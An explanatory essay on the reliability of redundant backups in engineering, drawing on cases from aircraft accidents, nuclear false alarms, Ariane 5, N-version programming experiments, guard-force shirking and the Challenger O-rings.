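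In November 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas Airbus A380 about six minutes after it left Singapore. Van Rensselar (2013), in *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, reports that a metal fragment severed a hydraulic line in the wing and drained its circuit. The aircraft landed safely. Van Rensselar considers redundant hydraulics a major reason modern aircraft are safe, despite flaws in the theory behind them. The two accidents suggest that backups can survive an explosion if no single fragment or burst of fragments can reach them all.

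Shared supplies can also spread a failure. In 2001, a fuel leak near one engine of an Airbus A330 left both engines without fuel, and the pilots had to glide to the Azores. The second engine was in good order, but it could not serve as a backup because it depended on the same fuel.

Engineers therefore try to isolate parts from one another, although they may disagree about how much isolation is enough. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring. The Europeans read theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. Downer takes this to mean that engineers cannot measure isolation precisely enough to include it in a reliability calculation. Separating the wires may still make an aircraft safer, even if nobody can say by how much.

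### The part that manages the backups

A backup is useful only if something detects that it is needed and brings it into use. When an airliner's engine fails, for example, an electronic supervisor senses the failure, cuts off the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the missing thrust. Downer calls such equipment a redundancy management system. It depends on its own sensors and wiring, which can also fail.

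Suppose that a main unit and its standby each fail with probability 0.0001. If they fail independently, both fail once in 100 million periods of use. But suppose also that the switch between them misses one failure of the main unit in every hundred. The system now fails if the main unit fails and either the switch misses it or the standby fails as well:

0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.000001.

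That is about one in a million, a hundred times worse than the multiplication rule predicts. Adding a second standby would barely help, because the switch would still miss the same failures. The calculation also leaves out cases where the switch shuts down a working unit.

Duplicating the switch doesn't solve the problem, because something must then choose between the two switches. Von Neumann's vote counter similarly limited what voting could achieve. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the Federal Aviation Administration on such core mechanisms, which "just have to work correctly." Engineers hope to make the mechanism that chooses simpler, and therefore more reliable, than the parts it manages, but these mechanisms tend to grow complicated. Manufacturers can also give the job to a person, such as a pilot. In other cases, regulators do not classify the mechanism as safety-critical, so the manufacturer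 doesn't have to prove its reliability to the same standard.

In January 1989, one of the two engines on a British Midland 737 failed, and the pilot mistakenly shut down the other. The plane crashed at Kegworth in England, killing more than 40 people. It could have flown on the good engine, but this redundancy depended on someone correctly identifying the failed engine and shutting it down.

Downer's account of why the pilot chose wrongly is inconsistent. In one place he repeats a claim that somebody had miswired the warning system. In another he cites the official accident report and presents the crash as an example of a fairly common pilot error. Perrow's argument does not depend on the doubtful wiring claim, because either way the decision about which engine to trust was a single point of failure, meaning one element whose failure can bring down the whole system. Downer adds that the cockpit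 had a second source of information, vibration gauges that indicated the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges were known to be unreliable.

Automatic systems that manage backups can also mishandle a failure. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upward and set off its stall warnings. One of its accelerometers had failed. There was a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would always put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly. The crew returned safely to Perth. Adding more accelerometers would not have corrected the mistaken assumption about how they fail.

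### False warnings of nuclear attack

A warning system can cause a disaster by falsely reporting an attack. According to a footnote by Downer, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly triggered nuclear wars. The cases in Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* are more mixed than this suggests.

One set of cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American missile-warning radars faced north, so the Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars toward Cuba in a program called Falling Leaves. The main radar was at Moorestown, New Jersey, with backups at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reprints long passages from Sagan's account. Sagan found evidence of at least three false warnings in logbooks, unit histories and interviews, although the official reports mentioned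 no serious ones.

On October 26 the Moorestown operators were shocked to see a missile on their screens, an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida that nobody had told them about. It took them a few tense minutes to recognize that it was flying away from the United States. The backup radar at Laredo was not yet working, so it did not cause this alarm. Sagan thought the lack of a second radar had made a false warning more dangerous, though he also observed that the Moorestown operators had identified the missile correctly without one.

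A safeguard did contribute to an alarm two days later. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Moorestown reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The operators rechecked the data, and the recheck seemed to confirm the attack. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) realized the alarm was false when the expected explosion did not occur. This fits Perrow's argument closely, because two harmless events coincided in a way nobody had planned for and the recheck reinforced the mistake. However, the encyclopedia article *Falling Leaves (radar network)* describes the tape and a satellite track over Georgia as separate false alarms on the same day. If that is right, the tape alone was enough to cause an alarm, and the case is less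 complex.

The test tape was for checking the equipment and was not a backup radar, but the backups could also have produced false warnings. Laredo went into service on the night of October 28 with inadequately trained crews who had no quick and accurate way to test the system. Thomasville was out of action for over 16 percent of the emergency. Radars with such problems might miss an attack or give a false warning, and officers would then have to decide which radar to believe.

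Sagan's other main case concerns Thule, Greenland, where the United States had an early-warning radar. In November 1961 headquarters lost contact with the station because an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado had cut several supposedly independent lines. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, alerted all its bases in the United States, and crews started their engines. In this case a backup helped to end the false alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that a B-52 already flying near Thule radioed the station and reported that no attack had taken place.

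Keeping armed bombers in the air also created a hazard. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed at Thule. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium around the wreck, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing Risk Nuclear War* (2016). Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* devotes a chapter to the accident, titled "Redundancy and Reliability". If the bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters could have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft that might have reported that the station was intact, which would have looked much like an attack. The case shows how a backup could have caused a false warning, but not how likely that was.

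In June 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip made command posts display a Soviet attack. Bomber crews again started their engines. Borning (1987) reports that the duty officers doubted the alarm because NORAD itself had no sign of an attack and the command posts were receiving different information. They canceled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* also credits comparing several warning sources. Landau wanted redundancy to detect errors in this way. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan wrote about these alarms without access to documents that the government has since declassified.

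These cases support Perrow's claim that safeguards can interact with a system in unforeseen ways. They do not show that backups made accidental war more likely on balance, because separate sources of information exposed the false alarms of 1961 and 1980. In the Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, the engineer Nancy Leveson attributes the lack of losses from such alarms mostly to very conservative engineering, while Sagan raises the possibility of extraordinary luck. A few alarms that ended safely are not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

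### Removing the hazard instead

Leveson and colleagues accept much of Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he wrongly assumes that making a system safer always makes it more complex. A chemical plant can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. An engineer can give two connectors different shapes so that nobody joins the wrong wires. Each change makes a whole class of accident impossible or much less likely without adding a backup. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

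Dulac and colleagues add that designers don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the damage. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways the ship might sink. This weakens Perrow's argument, which relies heavily on people's inability to predict how parts will interact.

Perrow's position is closer to that of Leveson's group than the word "inevitable" implies. He writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the jet engine is simpler and more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. He allows that nuclear plants may become highly reliable in time. He and Leveson's group therefore agree that a simpler, more loosely coupled design reduces the danger, but they disagree about how often people will choose such a design and whether it can do the job.

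Simpler systems are often less efficient or less capable. Perrow describes Canadian reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. He says the American power industry took a design from the nuclear navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to achieve economies of scale. Dulac and colleagues grant that complex, tightly coupled designs often let a system do more or work more efficiently. Some of their proposed alternatives, such as monitoring devices and interlocks, also add parts, so Perrow's objection applies to them. It applies less to removing a hazard altogether.

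Nuclear weapons provide examples of both approaches. Leveson (2020) credits the prevention of accidental nuclear detonations to simple mechanical systems and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Broadly, engineers keep stray energy away from the detonators, require an arming signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate, and design the weapon so that damage from a crash or fire disables it. But according to Sagan's review in The American Scholar, weapons engineers had to overcome opposition from senior Air Force officials to get new safety devices installed. The 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile in its Arkansas silo, along with other accidents, led to the use of solid instead of liquid missile fuel and to less sensitive explosives, which reduced the hazard at its source.

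A design can also have too little redundancy. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after Boeing made a late change to an automatic system meant to prevent stalls. Right Attitudes (2020), a management blog, explains that the system relied on a single sensor, and that Boeing's safety analysis had classified a failure of the system as less than catastrophic. Because the system could push the nose down, one false reading was enough to endanger the aircraft.

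A second sensor would have added a part and required something to compare the two readings. The comparison could not have identified the faulty sensor, but the system could have switched itself off when the readings disagreed and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. Both sensors would then have had to fail in a similar way to cause the same danger. This would have added little complexity, because the comparison would only have needed to detect a disagreement. On Flight 232, by contrast, another hydraulic line through the same part of the fuselage would have given little protection, and moving one of the existing lines might have done more.

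## Failures that disable every backup at once

On Flight 232 the damage spread from a broken part to healthy ones, which engineers call propagation. Distance and shielding can prevent propagation, but they do much less against a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables all the backups directly. Each backup would have failed even if the others had not been there.

### The beta-factor model

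Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each part's failures into a fraction β (beta), which disable all the backups together, and the rest, which happen independently. If each of n identical parts fails with probability p over some period, the chance that they all fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

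If two parts each fail with probability 0.0001, and 5 percent of those failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005. The probability that both parts fail independently is 0.000095², or about 0.000000009, which is too small to matter. The pair is therefore about 20 times less likely to fail than a single part. If all failures were independent, it would be 10,000 times less likely to fail.

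A third part reduces only the independent term, so the total falls from 0.000005009 to 0.000005000. Adding more parts can never make the system more than 1/β times better than a single part. The table gives the improvement over one part for several values of β.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Improvement with two parts | Improvement with three parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |
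| 1 in 1,000 | 909 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times | 100 times |
| 1 in 20 | 20 times | 20 times |
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 10 times |

Engineers estimate β largely by judgment. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, they answer checklist questions about a system's design and operation and convert the scores into an estimate. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every part, when a real one might disable two out of three.

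The formula also leaves out backups that have already failed without anyone noticing. Downer reports that in 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control for this reason. The control relied mainly on one of its two slides, so the other could break unnoticed and leave the aircraft a single failure away from disaster for long periods.

### Where shared failures come from

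Identical backups share the same design flaws. In June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, although it carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its orientation and movement. One sent data to the flight computer while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had carried the software over from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The flight computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output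 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The designers had specified that a unit should shut down whenever it detected an error. This makes sense if the unit has a random hardware fault and a working backup can replace it. The Board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures" and pointed out that two healthy units had shut down under this rule when they could have kept supplying their best estimates. Redundancy did some harm here, because the designers would have had far less reason to make the rocket's only unit shut down.

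Backups that work side by side face the same conditions. On June 24, 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines failed within minutes, 80 nautical miles from land. The aircraft glided out of the cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Having four engines protected the aircraft well against broken parts, which usually affect one engine at a time, but gave it hardly any protection against ash, which entered all four.

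A maintenance error can disable several backups at once, even if each works well on its own. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was carrying 172 people from Miami to Nassau when all three of its engines began to run out of oil. During the night, mechanics had replaced the magnetic detector that collects metal particles, a sign of wear, from each engine's oil. None of the new detectors had the O-ring seals that stop oil from leaking. The crew shut down one engine and turned back, and then the other two failed. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down.

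Downer writes that the same personnel had checked all three engines, but the NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) describes two mechanics who made the same mistake. One serviced two engines and the other serviced the third. Their instructions required them to fit new seals, but both believed that someone else did this, because the detectors they collected from the foreman's office always had seals on them. That night the office had no detectors left, so one mechanic drew three without seals from the stockroom, and both men installed them without checking. They then turned each engine over for about 10 seconds to look for leaks, but the airline's later tests showed that a leak took about 20 seconds to appear.

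The second mechanic therefore added little independence. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans must assign a different person to each engine when both need the same job. This guards against one person's slip, but not against a mistaken belief that the whole workshop shares. Servicing the engines on different nights would probably have worked better on the L-1011, because the first leak would have appeared while the other two engines were sound.

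The mechanics were replacing detectors so often because Eastern, after problems with this type of engine, had tried to improve safety by inspecting the detectors about every 22 flight hours instead of every 90. Each inspection could reveal a worn engine, but it also created a risk that mechanics would make the same mistake on all three engines. In 20 months the airline had recorded 12 incidents involving detectors or seals. It had blamed the mechanics each time and had not changed the procedure after the first three incidents.

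When the gauges for all three engines read zero, the crew suspected that the gauges were faulty. The captain later put the odds of losing all the oil at "one in millions," the kind of figure the multiplication rule gives. The NTSB considered this reasoning logical and found that the crew could have done little else in the five or six minutes before the next engine failed. The crew's confidence in the backups was misplaced, but it probably did not make the emergency worse.

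### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The two units on Ariane 5 ran the same software, so a natural remedy is to have different people write the software for each unit. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer, as in von Neumann's scheme. Parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a later NASA experiment, cautions in its abstract that this does not automatically hold for design mistakes.

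In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson described an experiment testing whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. (Leveson, an engineer, later criticized both Perrow and the Berkeley group.) Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

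Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each version so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected in the million. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

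To test whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a joint failure if the versions are independent. The result measures how far the observed number lies from the expected one, in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 would have let them reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and they obtained 100.51.

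Copying probably does not explain the shared faults, because the ones Knight and Leveson examined first all involved versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification.

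### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

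p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The multiplication rule gives only the p² term, so it is correct only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are so easy that every programmer's version handles them correctly, and that each version independently has a 0.07 probability of failing on an input from the remaining 1 percent. Each version then fails on 0.07 percent of all inputs, the average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.000049. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.0007² = 0.00000049, which is a hundred times too low. The versions can fail together this often even if the programmers never communicated.

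### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming on a small problem, without the discipline the method requires. They also cited a later UCLA experiment in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

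In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested its versions for independent failure. The team had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

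The later NASA experiment is strong evidence for Knight and Leveson's conclusion that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. The researchers ran 20 versions on 921,000 inputs and reached the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, worked on the experiment, and the programmers used methods close to those used at UCLA.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that voting produces a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error, since otherwise their disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, but a rocket in flight cannot safely stop.

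In Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, the average version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on about 0.004 percent, roughly 17 times less often. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of about 30. These are substantial gains, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless. But von Neumann's formula predicts a factor of about 480 for three independent programs as reliable as their average version. Both experiments used small programs, so the figures may not apply to large ones.

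According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost long limited the method to safety-critical systems, but cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it. However, similar AI models may make similar mistakes.

### Making backups different

Design diversity means building backups for the same job in different ways, in the hope that they will have different weaknesses. N-version programming is one form of it. Some manufacturers simply keep the design teams apart, while others require the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages.

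Downer argues that neither approach guarantees independence. Engineers with similar training tend to produce similar designs. A manager who orders two teams to differ must decide what counts as a difference, which could mean wires of another thickness or no wires at all. Experiments show that diverse backups are safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would be.

Design diversity might not have saved Ariane 5. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, so a second team writing separate software for the backup would have worked from the same incomplete document. Its program would have kept working only if the programmers had happened to choose a larger number format or a different response to errors.

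Functional diversity goes further by having backups rely on different inputs. One instrument might use temperature and another pressure. Navy navigators compare a satellite position with the ship's bearing from known landmarks, and some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Agreement between such sources is more trustworthy than agreement between two identical instruments, because fewer causes could make both wrong. But extreme temperatures often accompany extreme pressures, and moisture or violent shaking can damage both temperature and pressure instruments.

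When all three of the L-1011's engines stopped, a different kind of backup, a small auxiliary power unit, kept supplying electricity and hydraulic pressure, so the pilots could still operate the controls. It could not replace the lost thrust, but it gave them time to restart an engine.

### Why tests cannot prove independence

Engineers who suspect that two parts do not fail independently can test them together and count how often both fail. Downer argues that for very reliable systems this defeats the purpose of the multiplication rule, which was to spare engineers from tests too long to carry out. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pair fails together no more than once in 100 million periods, they would have to run it for about 300 million periods without a joint failure.

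Tests can still reveal strong dependence, as Knight and Leveson's did. With β at 5 percent, the pair in the earlier example would fail about once in 200,000 periods, which a long test might detect. With β at one in 10,000, it would fail about once in 50 million periods. That is twice as often as the multiplication rule predicts, but few tests could run long enough to show it. A successful test therefore cannot rule out the weak dependence that matters at very high reliability. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

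Yet airliners are generally about as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this mainly to experience and not to the calculations. Regulators have extensive records of earlier aircraft and require new designs to resemble those aircraft closely. In industries with less experience or faster change, regulators have to rely more heavily on calculations that assume backups fail independently.

### Less benefit, but not necessarily harm

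Shared failures reduce the benefit of a backup without making it harmful. Even if 5 percent of a part's failures also disable its backup (β = 5 percent), adding the backup prevents about 95 percent of the system failures that would occur with one part. A backup makes the system less safe only if it adds a hazard of its own, as an extra engine can, or leads people to design or operate the system less carefully. Perrow and Sagan are therefore right that common causes make redundancy less effective than calculations that assume independent failures suggest, but they need further evidence to show that redundancy causes accidents.

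Shared failures weaken Landau's claim of geometric gains more, because it holds only for independent units. Once a system has two units, making them less alike may prevent more failures than adding a third. In the example above, cutting β from 5 to 2.5 percent would prevent nearly 280 times as many failures as adding a third unit would.

This criticism applies less to the Berkeley researchers' account of aircraft carriers. Many of the backups they describe overlap instead of duplicating one another. They also based their estimate of serious arresting-gear errors on the fleet's experience instead of multiplying probabilities, so it reflects any shared failures that had already occurred. But experience cannot show how frequent a shared failure will be if it has not happened yet. Before 1982, for example, airlines' experience with the 747 had not alerted them to the danger of volcanic ash.

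The multiplication rule becomes dangerous when people use it to decide which precautions to skip. Airlines did not train 747 crews for the loss of all four engines. NASA knew of problems with the space shuttle's O-rings but kept flying it, partly because each O-ring had a backup, until the loss of Challenger.

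## How people slacken or take more risk when they have backup

Under the multiplication rule, a backup's chance of failure is a fixed number. This is reasonable for a pump, which runs the same with or without a second pump. But people usually know when someone else can cover for them, so they may work less carefully (social shirking) or take bigger risks (overcompensation). Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He also warned of common-mode failure. For example, one guard who secretly works for the attackers could let them past all the others.

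Common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation affect different parts of the redundancy calculation. Suppose a site faces r dangerous situations a year, and each of n guards independently fails to deal with one with probability p. The site then suffers an average of r × pⁿ disasters a year. Common-mode failures make guards fail together, so pⁿ underestimates the chance that they all fail, even if p is correct. Social shirking makes p rise as n rises. Overcompensation raises r, for example when managers who feel well protected run more hazardous facilities.

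### Sagan's guard force

Sagan illustrated shirking with an invented example. One guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, and any one of them can stop an attack, the effectiveness of the whole force is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With two guards, each is 60 percent effective and the force is at its most effective, at 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent. A third guard lowers the total slightly, and a force of four, at 76 percent, is barely better than a single guard. With six guards, nobody does anything, so the force is useless.

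In the same example, two guards outperform a lone guard who is 75 percent effective as long as each stays more than 50 percent effective, because 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Adding the second guard therefore helps unless shirking cuts each guard's effectiveness by a third or more.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, answered Sagan in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards should not be treated as independent, but showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed 15 points for each new guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness rises to almost 100 percent and stays there.

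Bunn also assumed a case in which adding guards at first raises each guard's effectiveness, then lowers it. A lone guard at a large site is only 10 percent effective. Each added guard multiplies individual effectiveness by 1.2 until the force reaches ten, and by 0.95 after that. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force under all four assumptions.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Rise, then decline |
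|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sagan's warning still holds in a weaker form on the 0.85 curve, where fourteen guards are slightly worse than one. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible than subtraction because experienced people around the world use large numbers of guards, and presumably don't think guards become useless in groups of six. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint is that officials add guards without finding out whether they help. Bunn's stronger point is that nobody had published data on the real curve, which may differ between facilities and countries. Sagan later said, in the transcript of a Stanford panel (CISAC's *Insider Threats*, 2017), that the exchange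 had made both men realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

Adding guards may improve security at some force sizes. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A force large enough to win might stand and fight. A larger force can also use a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. Guards of Russian nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but one traitor matters less in it. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but twenty guards could probably cope.

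Bunn also gives reasons that support Sagan. A site that expands its guard force quickly may work its guards overtime, hire people after weaker background checks, or hold down pay. Bunn cites interviews and other evidence that all three happened at some American plants after regulators ordered more security in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. A site could avoid these problems by spending more or expanding more slowly.

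Sagan's formula may suit guards badly, because it assumes that any one of them could stop the attack. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish "true redundancy", in which an organization needs only the best result from several identical units, from "expanded capacity", in which it uses all their results. Two guards watching the same gate for an intruder are redundant in this sense, but twenty guards in a gunfight are mostly added capacity, which the formula does not describe. Bunn also objects to measuring effectiveness against an unspecified threat, because enlarging a force may not help against three attackers but may help a great deal against ten.

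Mock attacks at American nuclear sites, in which both sides carry a more realistic version of laser-tag weapons, allow some measurement of how guards respond to having backup. Bunn proposed using the results to learn how performance changes with the size of the force. But the guards know when a mock attack is taking place, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. They are more likely to shirk on an ordinary night after years without incident. The computer models that planners used were no better for measuring shirking, because they drew on records of small military battles and did not explicitly represent guards who relax when others are present.

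### Simulating all three effects

Without such data, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three hypotheses in a computer simulation. Whenever security appears to fall short of their goal, officials in the model hire guards until the gap closes or the money runs out. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the results supported two of the hypotheses. Common-mode failure made security fall as the guard force grew. Social shirking wasted guards and made the common-mode problem worse, but neither shirking nor overcompensation caused a lasting fall in security by itself.

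These results follow from the model's assumptions, which Ghaffarzadegan sets out in an earlier conference version. The common-mode failure is infiltration by terrorists. Supervisors can properly control only ten guards, so the chance that any given guard is an infiltrator rises steeply once the force exceeds ten. Increasing supervision along with the force removes most of the harm, which is useful advice but also means that the fixed limit on supervision produced the backfire.

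Under the model's assumptions about shirking, a guard's effectiveness falls to 70 percent of normal when a site has 20 percent more guards than it needs, to 60 percent when it has 50 percent more, and to 55 percent when it has at least twice as many. Because effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, total protection cannot collapse as it does in Sagan's example. But a small expansion still reduces security. Ten guards at full effectiveness provide ten units of protection, while twelve at 70 percent provide 8.4, and the site needs more than 17 guards to get back to the original level. Shirking is therefore merely "inefficient" only if officials can afford to keep hiring.

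In the model, managers overcompensate by opening more risky facilities when security looks good, until the guards are only just adequate again. Security ends up roughly where it started but with no margin, so a few infiltrators are enough to cause a serious decline. The simulation cannot show whether real managers behave this way.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, analyzed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The pilots had to identify any target by eye before firing, and having a second pilot was supposed to make that identification more reliable.

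The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and took them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. After his own pass, the wingman radioed "tally two", which meant he could see two aircraft, but the leader heard it as agreement. The wingman had not positively identified the helicopters, but he did not say so, and he relied on the leader's judgment. Each pilot therefore treated the other's identification as a check on his own. The wingman was also the senior officer, which gave the leader more reason to expect a correction if he was wrong.

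An Air Force radar plane with a crew of 19 provided further backup, and some of the crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier. No one on board warned the fighters. Snook attributes this partly to diffusion of responsibility, since several people could have kept track of the helicopters but none saw it as clearly their own job.

Shirking only partly explains the accident, because the two pilots also shared sources of error. Nobody had told either of them to expect friendly helicopters in the area, and both saw Black Hawks fitted with external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds. Two conscientious pilots might have made the same mistake independently. The second identification, which everyone counted on, never took place, but the accident record cannot establish that the wingman would have looked harder if he had been alone. Without knowing that, one cannot blame the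 deaths on shirking.

### The second O-ring

The Challenger disaster of January 28, 1986, is a case of overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they have backup. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, so that the second would hold back the hot gas if the first failed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the rings and advised against launching. The company's managers overruled them. In their written recommendation to NASA, the managers stated that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch. A joint leaked, and all seven crew members died.

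In 1982 NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant, because pressure at ignition could bend it and leave the second ring unable to seal. Many managers and engineers still thought of it as redundant. The cold was also a common cause that weakened both rings, as ash had affected all four engines of the British Airways 747. Confidence in the backup helped people to accept the conditions in which it was least likely to work.

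Taking more risk does not always cancel the benefit of a backup. In the earlier example, 5 percent of a part's failures also disabled its twin, so the pair was 20 times more reliable than a single part. People would have to make failures about 20 times more likely before they were worse off than with one part and their old level of caution. Overcompensation is most dangerous when people believe they have the ten-thousandfold gain calculated with the multiplication rule but have gained very little, as with Challenger's second ring in the cold.

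According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, NASA decided to launch Challenger after a long process in which it gradually came to accept O-ring damage as normal. She finds that NASA had similarly become used to foam breaking off the fuel tank before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. The foam damaged the heat shield, which had no backup comparable to a second O-ring. This suggests that people can persuade themselves to accept a risk even without a backup. Redundancy gave NASA's managers an argument for launching Challenger, but we cannot tell whether they would have called off the launch without it.

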